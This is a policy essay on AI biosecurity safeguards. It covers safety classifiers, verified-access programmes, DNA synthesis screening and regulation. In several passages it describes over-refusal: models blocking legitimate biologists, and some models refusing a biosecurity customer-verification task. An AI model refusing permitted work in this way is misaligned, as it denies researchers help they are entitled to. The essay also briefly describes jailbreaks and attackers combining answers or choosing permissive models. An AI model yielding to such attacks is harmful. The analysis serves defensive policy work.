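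The baseline for marginal risk can also rise over time. On the pathogen test, Beam had the highest score of the 13 open-weight models, at 61%, but the runner-up had 60.7%, so on that test Beam added almost nothing to what was already available. The next developer can compare its model with Beam and reach the same conclusion. If each of ten successive models were only 5% more capable than the last in some dangerous respect, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the tenth model would be 63% more capable than the one that preceded all ten.

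To avoid the creeping baseline, a developer could compare each new model with the systems available on a fixed date, as well as with its current rivals. The assessment would then include the accumulated increase, whoever caused it.

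## Can more precise safeguards and verified access remove the pressure?

Researchers have little reason to leave a strict provider that rarely blocks legitimate work. More precise filters can avoid blocking most people with everyday biology questions, but they cannot distinguish a vaccine developer from an attacker who sends the same request. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also offer verified access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. These programmes favour established institutions, so the researchers who remain blocked may be the ones who can most easily turn to a permissive system.

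### How a classifier trades one error for another

A safety classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the provider blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more of the dangerous requests but also more of the harmless ones. With a better classifier, the scores of dangerous and harmless requests overlap less, so the provider can miss fewer dangerous requests and block fewer harmless ones at the same time.

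In this invented example, the scores for harmless and dangerous requests each follow a bell curve. The first classifier scores the average dangerous request two standard deviations above the average harmless one, and the better classifier scores it four above.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Low | 50% | 2% |
| First | Midway between the averages | 16% | 16% |
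| First | High | 2% | 50% |
| Better | Midway between the averages | 2% | 2% |

A provider that has only the first classifier and fears a catastrophe will choose the low threshold and frustrate half of the biologists who use its system, much as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. With the better classifier, it could catch at least as many dangerous requests while blocking only 2% of the harmless ones.

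Anthropic has published figures for two generations of classifiers meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers, using artificial examples generated from written rules. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%.

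*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, with about 1% extra computation. Most of the saving in computation comes from using two stages. A lightweight check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more computationally intensive classifier, which reads the question and answer together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first stage wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly blocks 2% of those. The system then blocks only 0.1% of harmless exchanges and rarely has to run the second classifier, which takes more compute. But a dangerous exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage independently catches 95% of dangerous exchanges, the two together catch about 90%.

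The 0.05% figure is the most recent published rate, but it is a poor guide to how often biologists get blocked because it covers all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all the mistaken refusals were among them, 5% of biology requests would be refused by mistake.

The filters also had an easier task than Fable 5's. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes the company in 2025 as trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, while Fable 5's filter deliberately covers dual-use research as well. Anthropic has announced only a relative improvement for Fable 5's filter, the 85% cut in biology fallbacks in August 2026, and did not give its false-positive rate or compute use.

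Safeguards that are precise on ordinary traffic must also withstand attackers who look for weaknesses. By the time TIME published its report, Anthropic had learned of one "universal" jailbreak through its reward scheme. Such a prompt can make a system drop all its safeguards at once. Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid the finder $25,000. A provider that expects more such discoveries has a reason to keep a wider safety margin than its error rates alone would justify.

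### Giving part of an answer

OpenAI has tried to avoid an all-or-nothing choice between answering and refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain how the company trained GPT-5 to consider whether its answer would be safe, instead of deciding from the question alone whether to help. The model earns more reward for more helpful answers and is penalized for breaking the safety rules, more heavily for serious breaches. It can also earn reward by explaining why it won't help and suggesting a safe alternative. For a dual-use question, the best response is therefore often a general explanation without operational details.

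In OpenAI's tests, this method made answers to dual-use questions safer and more helpful than training the model to refuse did. The remaining unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. Partial help should also reduce the pressure to switch, since participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* minded it least.

However, a model cannot give a partial answer if a filter has already blocked the request, and such a filter caused most of GPT-5.5's refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal.

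Partial answers are less useful to agents than to people. A biologist can learn from a general account of how to design a protein, but the next program in a pipeline needs an actual sequence. Partial answers also allow safeguard arbitrage, because a patient user could combine them across several systems.

### When the request itself cannot settle the matter

Suppose 1,000 people send the same request for help growing a virus. Of these, 999 are making a live vaccine and one wants a weapon. A classifier that receives only the request must give all 1,000 the same score, so the provider must either block the 999 legitimate researchers or help the attacker, however much the classifier improves.

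More context helps only if an attacker can't fake it. The rest of a conversation may reveal what someone is planning, but a sophisticated attacker can disguise their plans. Anyone can claim to be a scientist, and a model can't check, so it was reasonable that such a claim did not reduce Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals in RefusalBench.

When two users send identical requests, a provider can tell them apart only by using reliable information from outside the conversation, such as proof of who each user is and where they work.

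### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. By August 2026, it had enrolled the first participants, though it did not say how many. In September, it released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and said it was coordinating with the government to admit more partners at home and abroad. R&D World described the programme at the time as invitation-only.

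According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply to the programme for access to the company's most capable model for biology. Anthropic says the programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. That may be useful because biologists have complained about refusals from those models for longest.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that participants would get safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all other safeguards would stay in place. Its announcement did not list the checks applicants must pass.

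Mythos 5.1 could save protein designers much of their laboratory testing. Anthropic had it design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for laboratory tests. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. At those rates, a laboratory would have to test about 10 designs to find five working binders, instead of 33 to 50. The targets included a protein from the deadly Nipah virus and EGFR, the human protein that RefusalBench uses in one of its harmless requests.

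A researcher outside the programme loses more from the safeguards than from not having Anthropic's best model. On a later protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Anthropic could therefore, in principle, give many protein designers most of what they want without giving them access to Mythos.

Outside biology, the programme makes little difference. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research by agents, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap could also be due to chance, since the company reported a standard error of about four points on the same test in September.

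Two other Anthropic schemes look similar but leave the restrictions in place. In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Applicants had to be principal investigators, or the equivalent, at an academic or non-profit institution, and could add members of their labs. Researchers in biology and chemistry could use only Opus-class models. Anthropic also gives projects up to $50,000 in free credits. It screens these applications for biosecurity risks but does not give successful applicants access to non-public models. A virologist could therefore pass the biosecurity screening and still have her requests blocked.

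### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI divides access for biologists among several programmes:

| Programme | What it offers | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's main models for biological work | Vetted organisations |
| GPT-Rosalind | A specialised model for the life sciences | Approved users at eligible organisations |
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services | Select institutions with service agreements |

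OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and how they plan to use the models. It directs those that need the most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 as a research preview. OpenAI's *Request access* listed legitimate scientific research among the conditions for joining and said the company might turn some applicants away because places were limited. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations anywhere in the world could apply from 11 September, when Anthropic's programme was still open only to Americans.

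OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements can request the model, but their subscription does not automatically include it. For its special access programme, OpenAI also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

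Google's best-known access schemes cover particular tools. In February 2025, it opened its AI co-scientist, which proposes and ranks research hypotheses, to research organisations through a Trusted Tester Program. Google DeepMind also lets academics request the parameters of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, for non-commercial use. Google does not promise vetted biologists fewer refusals from Gemini under either scheme. This became more important when Google tightened Gemini's safeguards in the summer of 2026.

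### Who stays outside?

Institutions can prove that they are legitimate more easily than individuals can. A drug company has a legal department, a biosafety committee and perhaps an existing contract with the provider. Most of OpenAI's conditions are about organisations, and a two-person start-up or an independent scientist may have little evidence to offer.

Anthropic's free credits have a similar bias. Any researcher can apply, but Anthropic counts affiliation with a research institution as part of an applicant's scientific merit. A doctoral student can join a laboratory's discounted plan only after the head of the laboratory has qualified.

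Access can also depend on country. In September, a Nigerian institution working on a Lassa fever vaccine could not have used Mythos 5.1, however strong its credentials. Lassa fever is mainly a West African disease, so the programme excluded researchers with a strong reason to study it. OpenAI's worldwide opening was an improvement, but institutions still have to show that they meet the company's standards, and laboratories in poorer countries may have fewer documents to do so.

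These researchers could also be the quickest to adopt permissive systems. A small laboratory has less money for an expensive provider and may not need a committee's approval to try an open-weight model. The Lassa researcher who took a project to DeepSeek fits this description, but one case doesn't show that excluded researchers switch more than others. Large companies also have reasons to use open-weight models, since they have secrets to protect and the computing power to run the models themselves.

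Excluded researchers may not have much effect on the market even if they switch providers more. A thousand poorly funded laboratories could bring a provider less revenue than one drug company. These researchers' choices might still influence what other scientists use, particularly if students keep the habits they form during training. The harm to science is more certain, because good projects at small institutions get worse tools.

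To find out whether denying verified access drives people away, a provider could compare applicants who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly failed. With their consent, it could ask both groups a year later which systems they used. Comparing strong applicants with weak ones would not be informative, because they differ in too many other ways.

### The cost of waiting and being watched

Even researchers who will eventually qualify for verified access may move their work to a permissive system while they wait for approval. In the earlier example, the strict system is worth $1,000 a month to Laboratory B and a permissive one is worth $9,000, so staying on the strict system during a three-month wait would cost the laboratory $24,000.

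Suppose that approval then reduces the strict system's refusal rate for the laboratory from 90% to 3%. The system is now worth $9,700 a month, or $9,770 with a backup, so the laboratory should return. But if switching back takes $5,000 of staff time, the laboratory needs about six and a half months to recover the cost, and a busy one might not bother. The provider therefore gains more by approving access quickly than by granting the same access late.

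Monitoring also has a drawback. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. A hospital may not be allowed to share patient data on those terms, and a company might not want its unpatented molecules on somebody else's servers.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that runs automated checks on data that stays in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is available, cybersecurity customers who already have an agreement not to store data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic does not offer this exception to life scientists.

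Some of those scientists could also see Anthropic as a competitor. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes research partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines. It also describes Anthropic's own drug discovery, including programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. A biotech company in the same field would be asking a potential rival for permission to use its best tool, and by default letting that rival keep its data for a month. Anthropic says it retains the data for safety monitoring, but a cautious company might still prefer to run an open-weight model on its own machines.

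### Could a verified scientist be the attacker?

Checking someone's identity does not prove that they mean well. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any credential check.

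Anthropic says it flagged and stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons, according to Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments*. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) describes the disclosure more cautiously, as examples in which the models could have been used towards such weapons, and notes that it met some scepticism. If the disclosure is accurate, scientific training is weak evidence of good intentions, but it also suggests that monitoring can catch some of the people whom credential checks would let through.

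Governments are a harder case. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could apply for access through a genuine institute that also does real medical research.

Verification can still reduce the risk considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 people seeking help with dual-use biology is malicious, and that verification admits 90% of legitimate applicants and 5% of malicious ones.

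- Among verified users, about one in 180,000 is malicious.
- Among everyone else, about one in 1,050 is malicious.

Unverified users are now far more likely to be dangerous than verified users, which makes strict filters for unverified users easier to defend. Yet more than 99.9% of unverified users are still harmless. The benefit also depends heavily on the 5% pass rate for malicious applicants. If they were as likely to pass as legitimate applicants, verification would only give some of them better help.

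A provider can limit the damage by keeping other safeguards on after it gives someone verified access. The model's own refusals matter more if the provider has turned its filters off, which is why the weakness SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra was worth fixing.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic by default leaves any human review of suspicious activity to the customer. Colleagues may be the best judges of whether a request fits somebody's project, but in a very small company, the attacker could be the reviewer. It is hard to give customers this added privacy without weakening independent oversight.

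Attackers could also steal a verified scientist's account instead of applying for one. The provider could then investigate the name and usage record on the account, neither of which it would have if the attacker ran an open-weight model at home.

### Does verification preserve restraint or narrow it?

Verification deliberately lets a strict system give some people help that it still withholds from others. Whether this better protects the public depends partly on where the people it now helps would otherwise have gone.

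Consider 100 biologists who do dual-use work. Half use a strict system that refuses 90% of requests classed as dangerous, and half have moved to a permissive one that refuses 10%. The strict provider then verifies 40 of them, 20 from each group, and refuses only 20% of their requests. If everyone makes the same number of requests, the averages change as follows:

| | Before verification | After verification |
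|---|---|---|
| Biologists using the permissive system | 50 | 30 |
| Average refusal rate, all 100 | 50% | 38% |
| Average refusal rate, unverified biologists | 50% | 50% |

The usage-weighted refusal rate for all 100 falls by 12 points, although unverified biologists are refused as often as before. The 20 people who moved from the permissive system now work where a provider can monitor them. Anyone measuring restraint should report verified and unverified users separately, because the combined rate makes restraint appear to have weakened. The permissive system's developer has lost two fifths of these customers, but the system remains available to an attacker in either case.

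The result would be worse if verification mainly admitted people who would have stayed anyway. If all 40 had been using the strict system, the permissive one would keep its 50 customers, and the average refusal rate would fall to 22%. Large companies with existing contracts are the easiest applicants to admit but may be the least likely to leave, so the easiest programme to run could reduce selection the least.

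Providers could also start competing on how easily they grant access rather than on how little their filters block. If two providers have equally good models, researchers will prefer the one that approves them faster and asks fewer questions. Anthropic moved from invitations to open applications within about two months, and OpenAI opened access to GPT-Rosalind worldwide in the same autumn. Neither change shows that the checks became weaker, and both let in people who had good reason to complain. But a provider that loses customers to a rival's quicker approval process has the same incentive to relax its checks as it once had to loosen its filter. Outsiders would find relaxed checks harder to detect, because SecureBio can send the same prompts to a public model every week but cannot easily apply for access as many different scientists.

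## Can shared rules hold restraint in place across providers?

A common rule can protect restraint by preventing rivals from winning customers with looser filters, provided that it covers nearly every system researchers might switch to. Companies that make DNA to order have voluntarily followed a shared standard since 2009, and the US has only now begun to enforce one. The main AI laws require developers to plan for biological risks but set no minimum for what a system must refuse.

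### How a common rule changes the competition

Suppose two equally good providers, A and B, share $100 million a year of business from biologists. If one loosens its filter while the other stays strict, $20 million of it moves to the looser one. A loose filter also costs its provider $10 million a year in expected lawsuits and lost trust. The table shows what each earns in millions of dollars, with A first. All the numbers are invented.

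| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| **A loosens** | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $10 million more by loosening, whatever the other does, so both loosen and earn $40 million instead of the $50 million each would have earned if both had stayed strict.

Now suppose a regulator fines any provider that loosens. An expected fine of more than $10 million makes strictness the better choice whatever the other provider does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $20 million. Both providers should welcome the rule, because it secures the $50 million that neither could count on alone. As in the evolutionary games with regulators, this depends on somebody enforcing the rule properly.

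A third provider, C, operates in a country without the rule. Its permissive system is weaker, so it attracts only biologists whom the others block, and it takes $10 million from each strict provider.

| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | 40, 40 | 20, 60 |
| **A loosens** | 60, 20 | 40, 40 |

Each provider now gains $20 million by loosening, so the expected fine has to be twice as large. A and B also no longer profit from the rule, because each earns $40 million whether both are strict or both are loose. If C took any more of their business, they would earn more without the rule and might lobby against it. An attacker can go to C with or without the rule.

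### The DNA industry's voluntary standard

Laboratories can order custom DNA online, and a skilled person could use some sequences to rebuild a dangerous virus. Suppliers that screen orders compare them with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for anything flagged. Screening mostly benefits the public, so a supplier that skips it saves money at little apparent risk to itself.

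In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Three years after this scare, five major DNA suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and developed a common screening protocol, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has estimated that the consortium's members hold 80% of the world market. It concludes that about one order in five probably goes unscreened, which assumes that non-members do no screening. The estimate is undated, and one can infer little from market share about how many suppliers don't screen. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, a third of them in China and a quarter in the US.

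Checking customers costs much more than checking sequences. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite a cost of £0.10 to check the sequence in a gene-length order and £0.95 to check the customer. Once the software has flagged an order, the customer check costs £73.

Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 suppliers and related organisations for *Screening State of Play*. Most established consortium members said screening had a noticeable cost, particularly in staff time, but many considered it reasonable. Seven organisations passed some of the cost of screening or trade paperwork on to customers. Kane and Parker had approached 56 organisations, and those that agreed to talk were probably more committed to screening than the rest.

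Screening adds proportionally more to the price of an order as DNA gets cheaper. A $1 check adds 1% to the price of a $100 order but 10% to a $10 order. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* warned in 2017 that companies that screen could become uncompetitive for this reason.

AI could make customer checks cheaper, but refusals have been an obstacle here too. Acelas and colleagues had language models gather information about 41 customers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was about as accurate as human experts and cost $1.18 per customer, including human review, compared with $14.04 for people alone. The checks are meant to prevent biological attacks, but several models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, frequently refused the task on biosecurity grounds, so the team excluded them and used models that cooperated.

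### Did customers leave the companies that screen?

*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes a risk that companies that screen will lose customers who want faster delivery and less review, but nobody appears to have measured how many have left. If these companies do hold most of the market after years of screening voluntarily, the disadvantage cannot have been severe. However, a single undated estimate cannot show whether their share is rising or falling.

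In the most concrete case, however, an American funding condition made screening a selling point in Germany. IFP reports that at least one German supplier adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants.

That case supports the argument in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) that American market-access requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty. A large buyer can reward restraint through the same market pressure that frustrated customers can use to punish it.

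### What the US, UK and EU now require

As recently as July 2026, no country explicitly required DNA suppliers to screen their customers, according to Acelas and colleagues. On 5 November, the White House issued a policy that ties screening to federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works:

1. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
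2. To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified.
3. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
4. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution.

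The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Such a supplier is like C in the example, except that it can operate inside the US.

The journal *Science* collected reactions to the new US rules on synthetic DNA, which 王 (2026) relays in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether the standards institute would get the money to carry it out. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only within the US.

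Congress could close the domestic gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which two senators introduced in January, would require the Secretary of Commerce to write security regulations for DNA synthesis. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and cover every supplier, regardless of the buyer.

The UK still relies on voluntary guidance, although IFP reports that the government has made mandatory screening a priority. IFP also cites a British analysis that found each £1 spent on mandatory screening would save society £3.50 in pandemic losses. The EU's Biotech Act may require customer checks, but it was still a draft in July.

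### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A DNA supplier can inspect each order before it ships, but nobody checks each use of an open-weight model.

The closest equivalent in the DNA industry is the benchtop synthesiser, which prints DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Under the US policy, a new machine may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall notes that the policy does not cover the many machines already in laboratories. Open-weight models have no comparable control, and Steph Guerra of RAND says it is unclear whether developers will ever be able to build tamper-resistant safeguards into them.

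Partial coverage also protects the public better in the DNA market. IFP's model suggests that raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but that the benefit climbs quickly above 50–60%. IFP targets 80% coverage. At that level, an attacker who cannot tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden tracking device that reduced car theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one.

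With AI, it is easy to try again. Suppose 80% of systems have safeguards, and these catch 90% of dangerous requests. A request to a system chosen at random then fails 72% of the time. If one failure ends the project, the attacker succeeds 28% of the time. If the attacker can make five independent attempts without consequences, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%.

Attackers can also find out which AI systems refuse least. IFP warns against publishing lists of the DNA suppliers that screen, because a list would also reveal which ones don't. An attacker could similarly use the public BioTIER scores to choose a permissive model.

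The two industries also treat flagged requests differently. DNA suppliers usually follow up with the customer and ship the order if the explanation is satisfactory, so a false positive often just delays the order. An AI filter blocks the request immediately. Verified access is the closest equivalent to the supplier's follow-up, but the vetting happens before the request and covers only approved users.

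Even so, DNA screening can directly limit the harm from permissive AI systems, because it applies no matter which model helped design the sequence. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter in June 2026 asking the US to make screening mandatory. ChinaTalk adds that the burden would fall mainly on DNA suppliers, so the AI companies gave up little by signing.

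### What binds AI providers today?

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have had to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Marshall and colleagues expect these duties to push companies towards more formal and standardised risk assessments.

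In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can order a developer to withdraw a model or fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply and includes biological weapons among the risks they should assess. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and neither the act nor the code specifies what share of dangerous requests a model must refuse.

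California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore makes a company's commitments enforceable but lets the company decide what they are. If a framework allows a company to relax its safeguards when a rival does, relaxing them is not a violation. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

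In September 2026, six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own biology policy, but this check would not set a minimum standard for the policy.

China's 2024 technical requirements for generative AI services, TC260-003, set a numerical standard for refusals. Providers must test their systems on two sets of questions. A system must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. The questions to be refused concern matters such as political content and discrimination, but do not specifically cover biological weapons.

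| Measure | Legally binding? | What it requires | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Evaluation and reduction of serious risks | Covered if they pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Yes | A published framework that the developer follows | Covered if the developer is large |
| White House accord | No | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | Some signatories release them, but major Chinese developers have not signed |
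| China's TC260-003 | Regulators use it to assess public services | Minimum and maximum refusal rates for other subjects | Copies that people run privately escape it |

None of these measures sets a minimum refusal rate for dangerous biology. The European duties come closest, because the Commission could decide that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. But it would have to judge each case separately, and an order to withdraw an open-weight model would not retrieve copies already downloaded.

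### Could developers agree on a minimum?

Marshall and colleagues propose a shared definition of dangerous biological content that each developer could independently adopt as a minimum. It would cover at least the top tier of their benchmark, content they also want developers to remove from training data. A common minimum would leave less room for safeguard arbitrage.

Providers that adopted the standard independently would face the same pressure to loosen as strict providers in the first payoff table, but that pressure grows with the amount of legitimate work the standard blocks. Few researchers need the top-tier material. If loosening on those questions attracted only $2 million of business and still cost $10 million in expected lawsuits and lost trust, each provider would stay strict without a rule. Providers could therefore keep to a narrow minimum voluntarily, but probably not to one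 that included the middle tier.

Most developers have not adopted even the narrow minimum. Fear of losing biologists is a poor explanation, because few of them ask such questions. Some developers may see little risk in their own models or may not want to pay for better safeguards, much like the DNA suppliers that do not screen orders. A rule could force these developers to adopt the minimum.

Others want governments to set the standard. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) describe growing calls to replace voluntary consultations between AI companies and officials with official reviews of new models. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them that the public needs to know that the most powerful models get a national security review. Such a review could use a benchmark, and Marshall and colleagues want regulators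 to refer to standardised ones so that developers cannot choose the easiest test.

### Would a rule make over-refusal permanent?

A badly written rule could hold too much restraint in place. If a regulator fines providers for answering dangerous questions but not for refusing harmless ones, providers will refuse more harmless questions to avoid the fine. Competition would no longer correct this, because every rival would face the same fine and respond in the same way. A researcher whose question was mistakenly refused by one provider would then get the same refusal from the others.

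China's approach suggests limiting both kinds of error as a remedy, but the limits would be hard to choose. If a regulator had applied the Chinese figures of 95% and 5% to the original BioTIER results, none of the 52 models would have passed. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused enough of the dangerous questions, and both refused more than a fifth of the harmless ones.

With a lower requirement of 70% for dangerous questions, seven models would have passed, all from OpenAI or xAI. One of them, Grok 4.20, would have failed when Marshall and colleagues retested it in July, and by then Gemini 3.1 Pro would have passed. A regulator would therefore have to keep testing models after release. The lower requirement would still have excluded every open-weight model in the study.

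Any fixed list of dangerous topics also goes out of date. Marshall and colleagues recommend regular revisions, along with varied adversarial tests to catch shared blind spots. The US policy on DNA calls for a review at least every four years, which would be very slow for AI. A rule could instead set the acceptable error rates and let an expert body update the questions.

### Who gains from a rule, and who escapes it?

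Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. A $5 million testing programme would take 0.05% of annual revenue at a provider that earns $10 billion, but half at one that earns $10 million. Incumbents may also help write the standard. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator, among the risks of DNA screening policy. According to NTI, major American DNA companies support a law covering the whole market. They may want better security, but the law would also raise their cheaper rivals' costs.

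Exempting small developers from a rule protects competition but leaves some systems uncovered. California applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but a smaller company could release a model that biologists find good enough. A regulator could instead pay for shared tests and filters. IFP recommends free tools for screening DNA orders and customers, partly because the cost of customer checks has deterred smaller suppliers.

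The hardest objection to answer is that rules could push research towards systems outside their reach. ChinaTalk makes this point about DNA, because customers could send their orders to more permissive countries and China has about 34% of the suppliers. *Safety by design* similarly concludes that a legal requirement would need broad international adoption to be fair to competing companies. AI researchers would not even have to order from abroad, because they can run a downloaded model locally.

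Governments could respond by regulating buyers, as the US has done with DNA. A funding agency might require the scientists it funds to use AI systems that meet a shared standard, or to get permission to use any other. This would steer legitimate research money away from permissive systems, including open-weight models, but it would not stop an attacker who had downloaded one. It would also remove the easiest remedy for a mistaken refusal, which is to switch to a more permissive system, so the agency would need to give researchers a quick way to appeal.
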